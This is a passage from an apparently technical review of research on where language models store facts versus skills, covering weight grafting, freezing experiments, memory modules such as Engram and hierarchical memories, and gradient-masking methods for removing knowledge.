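| All feed-forward matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |

The last row leaves out the "down" matrix, which contains the feed-forward layer's values. The gate and up matrices determine how strongly the model uses each value. Training them alone produced almost the full gain, so the model could learn these skills largely by using its existing values differently.

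Arbitrary facts may be different, because in the grafting experiments on new films, good recall required both halves of the feed-forward layer. But training had changed both halves together, and the experiments separated those changes only afterward. If the down matrix had been frozen from the start of training, the model might have stored the facts another way. Zhu and colleagues taught no arbitrary facts, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

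Attention training caused little forgetting in LLaVA-OneVision, but attention also has far fewer weights than the feed-forward layers in models of this design. Attention training caused more forgetting in LLaVA-NeXT, where scores on the other benchmarks fell by 7.7 points. They fell by 8.7 points after training the gate and up matrices.

Much of the forgetting after training the feed-forward layers seems to be a bias towards certain answers. Some of the lost performance returned when the model learned the next skill, without any practice on the old tasks. After training on counting, the model had also started to mention numbers in ordinary captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more likely number words became in captions, the more performance the model lost elsewhere (rank correlation 0.84). A lower benchmark score therefore does not show that the changed weights held the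 missing knowledge.

### Does the attention output matrix do the reasoning?

Freezing the output matrix lowered the gain from attention training from 24.9 to 14.9 points. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) make the much stronger proposal that this matrix is the most important component for reasoning and that the other parts of the model mainly support fluent conversation.

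They compared ordinary models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length. In models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the output matrices had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. But the grafting experiments showed that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

An experiment in the same paper is better evidence. It moved only the output matrices from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights into the model's ordinary counterpart. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the ordinary model's score rose from two correct answers to six (6.7% to 20.0%). The full reasoning model got seven. Moving the query, key and value matrices instead lowered the score to zero. Moving the feed-forward matrices also lowered it to zero and made the model produce nonsense. The nonsense suggests that the feed-forward weights didn't fit the rest of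 the network, so this result is weak evidence about whether they contribute to reasoning. In models with 7 billion weights, moving the output matrices brought no notable improvement.

To avoid poor fit, Shao and Wu trained selected parts of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. They always trained the embeddings and the final output layer, because training failed without them.

| Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
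|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and final layer | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus attention output matrices | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus all attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| All weights | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training only the output matrices matched full training on AIME and nearly matched it on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it produced only a third of the improvement. The experiment shows that these matrices can learn much of what the worked solutions teach. It does not show whether feed-forward matrices could do as well, because no run trained them instead. In the LoRA experiments, feed-forward adapters did better than attention adapters on reasoning data.

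The evidence that conversation depends on other components is weaker still. Shao and Wu zeroed one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of a 64-layer model and graded its reply. The model still wrote sensibly without the output matrices but produced nonsense without the query or key matrices, so they concluded that conversation needs the query and key matrices. But zeroing the output matrices removes everything attention contributes in those layers, including any effect of the query and key matrices. If conversation survives this, it can't depend on either of them there. Zeroing only the query matrices makes each head read equally from every available position, and the intact output matrices then add this average to the residual stream, which seems to do more harm than adding nothing.

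The same type of matrix also took part in recalling new facts about films. The two findings are compatible because whatever an attention head retrieves has to pass through the output matrix, so changing that matrix during training can change almost anything attention contributes. Different heads, layers or directions could serve different purposes, and even the single head in the toy model by Li, Chen and Tong both copied text and recalled facts. If both findings hold, neither "memory" nor "reasoning" is a good name for this type of matrix.

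The film experiments also had a better control, because both models had already learned the format. In the reasoning graft at 1.5 billion weights, the average answer grew from 2,421 to 5,418 tokens. Some of what the output matrices transferred may have been a tendency to write longer solutions, which gives the original weights more steps of computation.

### Reinforcement learning changes few weights in many places

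Researchers often teach facts and skills by different methods. For facts, they usually train the model to predict each token of a text. For skills, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward favours the better ones. Any difference in which weights change might therefore come from the training method rather than from whether the model is learning facts or skills.

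The methods change very different shares of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, defined broadly to include training on pairs of better and worse answers, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

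The changed weights were spread throughout the network, so this doesn't necessarily mean that skills occupy a small part of it. Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, apart from the normalization weights, which hardly changed. The changes also spanned many directions. In the four models tested, their average rank was more than 99% of the maximum possible, whereas LoRA restricts each matrix to a low-rank change.

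Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The overlap was also above chance when the training data or the algorithm differed. The original model must therefore partly determine which weights change, whatever it learns in the new training.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the changes are sparse mainly because the models train on text close to what they would already have written. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own accepted answers also produced sparse changes, which supports this explanation. The number format may contribute too. The models store weights in bfloat16, where a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Training may have pushed some weights that appear unchanged by less than that.

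Reinforcement learning also gives a model less information to store. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt provides one bit of information, the whole run provides 320,000 bits. That would be enough to describe about 6,800 of the invented people in the biography experiments, at 47 bits each. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, and in the Thinking Machines experiments rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. A small change after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect how little information the rewards contained rather than how the model stores skills.

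### What it means for two changes to be orthogonal

Two groups of weights can overlap completely and still change in different directions. To compare directions, researchers write each fine-tuning difference as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖).

The numerator is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two changes to each weight. The ratio is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Orthogonal changes can still affect the same weights. In a model with two weights, for example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, although each alters both weights by the same magnitude.

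Two random vectors would also have a cosine near zero, because about half of the products of their matching entries are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. The cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n for random vectors of length n, or 0.0003 for a matrix with 10 million entries. Finding that fact and skill changes are nearly orthogonal therefore means little without a comparison.

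In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long documents, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers to questions about them. The weight changes from these two steps had an average cosine similarity of −0.0018. The similarity was 0.031 between two supervised changes based on different documents, and 0.026 between two reinforcement-learning changes. So changes of the same kind share something that a supervised change and a reinforcement-learning change do not.

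However, a cosine of 0.031 corresponds to an angle of 88.2 degrees, and a cosine of −0.0018 to 90.1 degrees. If 90.1 degrees shows that facts and skills are separate, 88.2 degrees would show that two sets of facts are almost as separate. The training method may also explain the similarity between changes of the same kind, since every fact change came from supervised training and every skill change from reinforcement learning.

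### Teaching facts and skills by the same method

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, avoided this problem by teaching facts and skills in the same way. Their facts were random tables that assign a digit to every pair of digits, so no rule could supply a missing entry. The student model knew 20 tables and had never seen five others. It could work through chains such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where each ∘ is a table lookup, but it could not work through branching expressions such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), which require keeping one result while working out another.

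One teacher model knew the five missing tables, and another could solve branching expressions using the 20 familiar tables. The student, Qwen3-4B, wrote its own answers and learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. It could gain either ability without the other. With one version of this training, learning from the first teacher raised its recall of the missing tables from 0.1% to 54.1%, while its accuracy on branching expressions fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. Learning from the second teacher raised accuracy on branching expressions from 1.8% to 76.4% and left recall at 0.1%.

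The researchers then compared the weight changes in three models, using LoRA adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices. The cosine similarity between a fact change and a skill change was 0.004 to 0.046. Between changes that had the same teacher and differed only in training objective, it was 0.48 to 0.82. They conclude that facts and skills use distinct directions "rather than competing for the same weights".

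The conclusion about weights doesn't follow, for the reason given above. The conclusion about directions needs a comparison between two sets of facts, because the runs with the higher cosines learned from the same teacher. Storing a sixth table might produce a change nearly orthogonal to the change for the first five. The control by Tang, Wang and Zhang suggests this is likely, because its cosine of 0.031 for two sets of documents falls within the range Tang and Yang found between facts and skills, though the models and training methods differed. Tang and Yang also used the same random seed for every run, so it is unclear how similar the changes from two separate attempts to teach the same thing would be.

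The size of a change was a poor guide to how well the student had learned. With reverse KL, the standard objective for this training, Qwen3-4B correctly answered only 10.9% of one-step questions about the new tables (each needs four correct lookups), compared with 76.8% of the branching problems. Yet the fact change was larger than the skill change (2.01 against 1.27). Reverse KL mostly penalizes the student for tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so it does little to raise the probability of the right digit when that probability is almost zero.

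New facts and new skills changed the different types of matrix in similar proportions. In one pair of runs on Qwen3-4B, the fact change measured 1.76 in the gate matrices, 0.95 in the query matrices and 0.74 in the attention output matrices. The skill change followed the same order, at 0.82, 0.50 and 0.49, although the output matrices had a somewhat larger share of it.

The fact and skill changes differed more clearly by depth. Fact changes were largest in the last nine of the model's 36 layers, while skill changes were generally larger in the earlier layers. This agrees with the late position of new film facts in Gemma and Llama, but it is the opposite of the claim that lower layers hold knowledge and higher ones reason. The result comes from a single model, and the division isn't clean, because the paper lists layer 34 among the skill's peaks, along with layers 3 and 11.

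### Adding a skill to new facts

A more practical test is to add a skill change to a model that has learned different facts. Tang, Wang and Zhang do this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on one set of texts, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to answer questions about them from memory.
2. Subtract the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it. The result is the skill vector.
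3. Fine-tune the original model on new texts, and add the skill vector to its weights.

Qwen2.5-7B was tested on questions about short passages that it had trained on but could no longer see. Adding the skill vector raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%, and from 30.1% to 38.1% on long documents. The skill vector came from other texts, so it could not have supplied the new facts and must have improved how the model used what it knew. This fits the earlier finding that models often memorize facts they cannot use.

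This is better evidence of separation than the cosines, because the skill works with facts that were not part of its training. But the original model answered 32.7% of the passage questions correctly before it trained on any of the passages. Adding the skill vector to that model would show how much of the gain depends on the new facts and how much comes from better use of old knowledge or a more acceptable answer style.

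Tang and colleagues attribute the success to orthogonality. They prove that if two changes to a layer are orthogonal, their effects on the layer's output are also orthogonal on average. The proof assumes that the layer's inputs vary equally in all directions, which need not be true. Suppose one change has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The two are orthogonal, but if the layer only receives the input (1, 0), both add the same vector, (1, 0), to its output.

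The order of training also mattered. On ten of the long documents, accuracy was 44.6% when the researchers added the skill vector after the model had learned the facts, and 36.5% when they added it first. If learning the facts changed the weights in the same way in both cases, the final weights would be the same and the order would make no difference. So the change that stores new facts depends on the skills the model already has, even if the two changes are nearly orthogonal.

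### Where learning can go and where it does go

Experiments that freeze some of a model's weights can show that the other weights are able to learn something, but they don't show that the model would normally learn it there. Zhu and colleagues taught counting by training only the attention weights, and Shao and Wu taught much of a reasoning style by training the output matrices and embeddings. When no weights were frozen, reinforcement learning changed nearly every matrix.

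Training without frozen weights shows where changes occur, but not which ones matter. Finding that out requires grafting the changes, because measuring their sizes or angles is not enough. The film experiments did this for new facts, with a control for format. A comparable test for skills would use the same original model and training method.

The lookup tables would suit such a test because the student already knows their format. An experimenter could train four copies of the student with no weights frozen, two on different sets of tables and two on different ways of combining results. Grafting each type of matrix and each quarter of the layers from the trained copies into the original student would show which changes it needs for each task. If the purpose of training determines where its effect lies, the groups of weights that work best for one set of tables should also work best for the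 other, and different groups should work best for the two skills.

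## Can a network be built so that its knowledge sits in known weights?

The experiments so far looked for a division between knowledge and computation in networks not designed to have one. Engineers can also try to create that division by setting aside certain weights for knowledge. They still have to check whether the knowledge went there and whether the rest of the network learned it too, which they can do by removing or replacing those weights and seeing what the network loses.

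The idea of a separate memory is older than the transformer. In 2014, Facebook's memory networks and DeepMind's neural Turing machine each gave a network a store it could consult while working on an input. Graves, Wayne and colleagues developed the neural Turing machine further in 2016. These stores mostly held information for the current task, while general knowledge from training still went into the weights. Later systems retrieved passages from a large collection of texts. Yang and colleagues, in their Memory³ paper, mention REALM, which retrieves once per question, and Retro, which retrieves again after every 64 tokens. Retrieved text can supply a fact, but it doesn't stop the network from also learning that fact in its weights.

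### Looking facts up in an added memory

Memory³ (2024) reads each text in a collection once and saves a small selection of the attention keys and values it computes. If that text is relevant to a later prompt, the attention layers read the saved vectors along with the prompt's own keys and values. The saved vectors are activations rather than ordinary weights, but each comes from a known text.

Yang and colleagues decide what to store in this form by its cost. For a piece of knowledge that the model will use n times, the total is

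cost of writing + n × cost of reading.

Training a fact into the weights takes a lot of compute, but using it afterwards takes little. Storing the fact as plain text takes little compute, but the model has to process the text each time it uses the fact. The researchers calculated that, for a model with 2.4 billion weights, saved vectors require the least total compute for anything the model will use between about 0.5 and 13,400 times. By this reasoning, knowledge used more often than that belongs in the weights, so the design does not aim for a network free of facts.

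Memory layers make the store part of the trained weights. Each layer has a very large number of key-value pairs but uses only a few for each token. In product key memory, a design from 2019, each key combines one half from each of two lists. Two lists of 1,000 halves each give a million keys, and the network can find the best matches by comparing its query with only 2,000 halves. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 version that added such memories to some feed-forward layers and improved factual scores. Better scores show that the added memory is useful, but the other layers could still hold many of the same facts.

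### One lookup in Engram

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University. (It is unrelated to the AI Engram formula for extracting memory traces.) Suppose the model has just read "Alexander the Great", with one token per word. The lookup then works as follows:

1. Convert each token to a standard form, so that variants such as "Apple" and "apple" share an entry.
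2. Take the last two tokens, "the Great", and the last three, "Alexander the Great".
3. Apply eight hash functions to each phrase. A hash function turns the phrase into a row number by fixed arithmetic. Fetch the corresponding rows from the memory's tables and join all 16 into one vector, e.
4. Multiply e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v. Compare the key with the residual vector h at the current position:

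α = σ(h · k / √d).

Here h and k are first normalized, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

5. Add αv to the residual stream, along with a small correction that depends on nearby earlier positions.

The number α acts as a gate that lets the model use the context to suppress an unsuitable entry. For instance, "the Great" could refer to Alexander, Catherine or Alfred. In examples from a trained model, the gate opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way".

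The row number in an Engram table depends only on the tokens, so the table receives no vector to transform and can't also act as a rotation. It can only return the rows for a phrase, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. But the rows don't have to contain facts. An entry for "By the way" holds knowledge of common wording, and one for a person's name may only help the model recognize who the text is about.

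Cheng and colleagues measured the module's effect by comparing two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any token. In one model, they replaced some of the experts with an Engram memory of 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
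| MMLU (57 subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult mixed tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

The two tests of simple recall improved less than the tests that require more reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with Engram, the early layers don't have to assemble familiar names and phrases, which leaves more layers for other processing. As evidence, they found that the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model. If they are right, much of the benefit comes from faster recognition, and the gains don't show that facts have moved into the memory.

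As a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory's output in the trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's parametric knowledge.

This conclusion is too strong. The rest of the network was trained with the memory switched on, so the later layers depended on the memory's output. If the memory normally helps the model recognize "Alexander the Great", switching it off could block facts about Alexander that are stored in the experts. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the model can often copy the answer from the text. The model still answered about 15% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so some facts were stored elsewhere.

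Because of the mismatch between training and testing, Cheng and colleagues concentrate on factual recall and reading comprehension, where they expect the clearest results. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how much reasoning depends on the memory. To check whether the remaining weights also hold facts, one could leave the memory off and briefly train those weights on text that contains none of the test facts. If the model then answered many more questions, the remaining weights must have already held the facts.

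### Fetching weights by topic

Apple's hierarchical memories handle the removal problem better. Pouransari and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 clusters by similarity, then kept dividing each cluster into 16 smaller ones until there were four levels. A cluster can have its own block of feed-forward weights. When a question arrives, a separate small model turns it into a vector, and the system picks the closest cluster at each level. It then adds the blocks for those clusters to the permanent network (the anchor) as extra neurons.

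The smallest anchor has 160 million weights and uses another 18 million at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion. During training, a block in the bank changes only when the model reads documents in that block's cluster, so unrelated documents can't overwrite the rare facts stored there, although they constantly change the anchor.

For comparison, the researchers trained a generic block of the same size as the fetched blocks and used it for every topic. They trained the anchor sometimes with this block and sometimes with the fetched ones. Unlike switching off Engram, replacing the fetched blocks with the generic one therefore keeps the model in conditions it was trained for.

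| Anchor size | Specific knowledge, fetched | Specific knowledge, generic | Common knowledge, fetched | Common knowledge, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 40.3% | 35.7% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| 410 million | 45.9% | 41.8% | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 54.9% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 64.4% |

Without the fetched blocks, scores on the specific-knowledge tests fell by about four points, while scores on the common-knowledge tests hardly changed. This is good evidence that the blocks contain something specific to their topics. But the two groups of tests don't correspond closely to facts and reasoning. The specific-knowledge group includes questions about physical common sense, and the common-knowledge group includes reading comprehension. Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

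The blocks may also contain more than facts. Because the system selects them by topic, a chemistry block could learn chemical notation and the usual form of a chemistry question as well as the properties of elements.

The anchor clearly holds some facts, and Pouransari and colleagues intend it to keep the common ones. To test rarer facts, they asked the 410-million-weight model for the atomic numbers of elements and blocked the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched each question. Accuracy fell from 70% to 20%. The remaining correct answers could have come from the anchor or from other blocks.

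Adding a memory to an existing model doesn't remove the knowledge already in its weights. When the researchers froze Llama 3.2 1B and trained a memory bank for it, the model scored 96.6% on atomic numbers both with and without the memory. Even if the bank had stored every atomic number, deleting it would have removed none of them from the model's original weights.

### Controlling which weights a text can change

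Another approach keeps the network's usual parts but limits which weights can learn from which texts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask m for each training example. Wherever the mask applies, the network replaces its activations a with

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a).

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms add up to a, so the mask doesn't change the network's prediction. During learning, however, only activations with a mask of 1 pass a gradient back to the weights that produced them.

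In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed the learning signal for the token "California" into a single entry of the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18 of a small language model. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also associated with this entry, although they had done this only for "California". They call this absorption. Once the chosen part has learned something useful, the network also uses it for related text without labels, and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption matters because nobody can label every text that mentions a subject.

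The researchers also tried to isolate knowledge of virology in a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the deletion alone was not specific to virology.

Cloud and colleagues then trained the damaged model on ordinary text for 32 steps and on two biology examples for 20 steps. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on biology but only 0.03 above on ordinary text. The difference remained when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than those tokens. This is evidence that the neurons held some knowledge of biology, but many other weights had also come to depend on them.

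### Why a separate place is not enough

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, studied this dependence with passages that a model memorizes. They first trained a model normally on 20,000 short stories and 100 others repeated 128 times each. Removing the memorized stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing random strings of tokens did. They infer that memorized text in ordinary language relies on the same mechanisms as other language. Studies of memorization often use random strings, so they may make removal look easier than it is.

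Ghosal and colleagues next tried a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated stories could change only one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other stories could change only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons also made it worse at predicting new stories, because they had been active during training and the other neurons had adapted to their output. The researchers call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified network. Controlling which weights an example changes therefore doesn't ensure that the rest of the network can work without those weights.

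Their alternative, memorization sinks, lets 70% of the feed-forward neurons learn from every text. The other 30% form a pool. Each text's identifier switches on the same 30% of the pool every time that text appears. After training, the experimenters switch off the whole pool.

The shared neurons can memorize a repeated story, but training on other texts keeps changing them and tends to erase the memory. The story's own pool neurons change less often, so the memory can build up there. Once those neurons can supply the story, training pushes the shared neurons less to learn it again. Different texts use different pool neurons, which also makes it harder for the shared neurons to depend on any particular ones.

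In the experiment with short stories, a normal model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the pool switched off, the new model had a loss on these stories about 66% as high as that of a model that had not memorized them. It predicted new stories about as well as the normal model did. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones.

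The shared neurons may therefore still hold a substantial part of the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues leave testing deliberate extraction to future work. The method also needs fairly reliable identifiers. It tolerated identifier errors in up to 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well when half of them had errors.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking, in work from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology, and trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. The rule depends on how an article is labelled:

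| Article | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

The researchers treated 90% of the non-biology articles as unlabelled, so most of the training was normal. The remaining 10% trained the network to work without the reserved weights, which should reduce co-adaptation. Unlike earlier gradient routing, this method calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for weights that should not change, so the learning signal still reaches other layers.

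After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the edited model with models that had never seen the biology articles, including one whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general performance, the edited model was worse at predicting biology text than these models. Its general performance was slightly worse than a normal model's, about equal to that of a normal model trained with 5% less computation.

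Shilov and colleagues tested the remaining weights for hidden knowledge by measuring how quickly the model relearned biology. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the normal model's level, the same as the model with the strictest filtering. A model edited with RMU, a method applied after training, needed only 13 million. Some of the first model's slow recovery came from its poorer general performance, but in the later stages it recovered about as fast as an undertrained filtered model of similar ability.

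They also measured how much information from unlabelled text leaked into the other weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved a few weights for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as a normal model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the information in the unlabelled text had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

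This is the strongest evidence among the masking experiments that the remaining weights held little of the target. But the target need not be a set of facts, since the same rule isolated the ability to speak Spanish, which is largely a skill. The reserved weights contain whatever the model learns from the labelled text, which for biology may include vocabulary, writing style and ways of reasoning as well as facts. Higher loss on biology articles doesn't show which of these the model lost.

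Open-book and closed-book questions, like those Merullo and colleagues used, would help to separate stored knowledge from computation. Shilov and colleagues expect that people could still give their model dangerous information in a prompt, as they can with models trained on filtered data. But their experiments measured the model's loss on biology text, not how well it used information from a prompt.

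A similar rule could apply to an existing mixture-of-experts model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) updates a set of removable experts only on hazardous text and the original experts only on general text. The routers, which choose the experts for each token, learn from both. The removable experts are unavailable during training on general text, and the paper's rationale is that hazardous knowledge in the original experts will then decay. But the attention weights, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen, so any facts already stored there will remain, even if the model can no longer retrieve them easily.

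### Calculating the weights from the facts

All these methods rely on training to put the knowledge in the right place. Dugan and colleagues instead calculate the weights of a feed-forward layer directly from a list of facts. Their layer has the form

D E (σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ax)),

where x is the key. G corresponds to the gate matrix in a Llama layer, A to the up matrix, and the product DE to the down matrix.

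In their simplest example, each key represents a pair of positions, with 1 in the first position, −1 in the second and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the pair (1, 2) should return the number 7. Its key is (1, −1, 0). G leaves the key unchanged and σ sets negative numbers to zero, so the gate is (1, 0, 0). The first row of A is (0, −7, −4), where the −4 belongs to the pair (1, 3). Multiplying this row by the key gives 7, and the gate removes the results of the other rows. Changing −7 to −8 would change the answer to 8 without affecting any other fact, so this fact is stored in a single known weight.

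The keys in a transformer are less orderly. For these keys, Dugan and colleagues choose G at random and solve a system of linear equations for A. The first part of the layer then returns a short code for each answer. D, which is also random, expands the code into a vector that matches the right answer more closely than any other answer. Each fact is now spread over many entries, but only A depends on which answer belongs to which key.

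ROME writes new facts into the down matrix, whereas this construction puts them in the up matrix. Both can work, so the form of a feed-forward layer doesn't determine which matrix holds the facts. Trained layers needed about a twentieth as many weights as the constructed ones to store the same facts. The construction is one way to store facts, and training may arrange them differently.

### Making the rest of the transformer use them

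A correct table is useful only if the rest of the transformer can supply the right keys. Dugan and colleagues tested this by placing one key among meaningless symbols and requiring a one-layer transformer to output that key's value at the end of the sequence. The attention layer has to find the key and pass it to the constructed layer in a usable form.

The researchers had to modify the transformer to make this work. Among other changes, they fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Attention could still choose which positions to read, but these matrices could no longer translate a key into another format or store part of its answer.

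As described earlier, replacing the feed-forward layer with one that held different facts changed the answers to match. This replacement also tests whether the rest of the network still holds the old facts. If the attention weights or embeddings had stored strong links to the old answers, those links would have competed with the new facts. The new answers were accurate, which rules out strong competition, but weak traces of the old facts could remain undetected.

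Ordinary transformers learn their value and output matrices together with their feed-forward layers. These matrices could store some of the facts, or produce keys in a format that works only with the feed-forward layer trained alongside those matrices. The successful exchange therefore shows that a transformer can keep its facts in a replaceable layer, but not that ordinary training produces one.

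Dugan and colleagues found that layers which pack more facts into the same number of weights tend to be harder for a transformer to use. They measured how much a layer's output can change when its input changes slightly, and transformers had more difficulty using the more sensitive layers. A replaceable store may therefore need more weights than the same facts would need in an ordinary network, because it has to tolerate small errors in the keys it receives.
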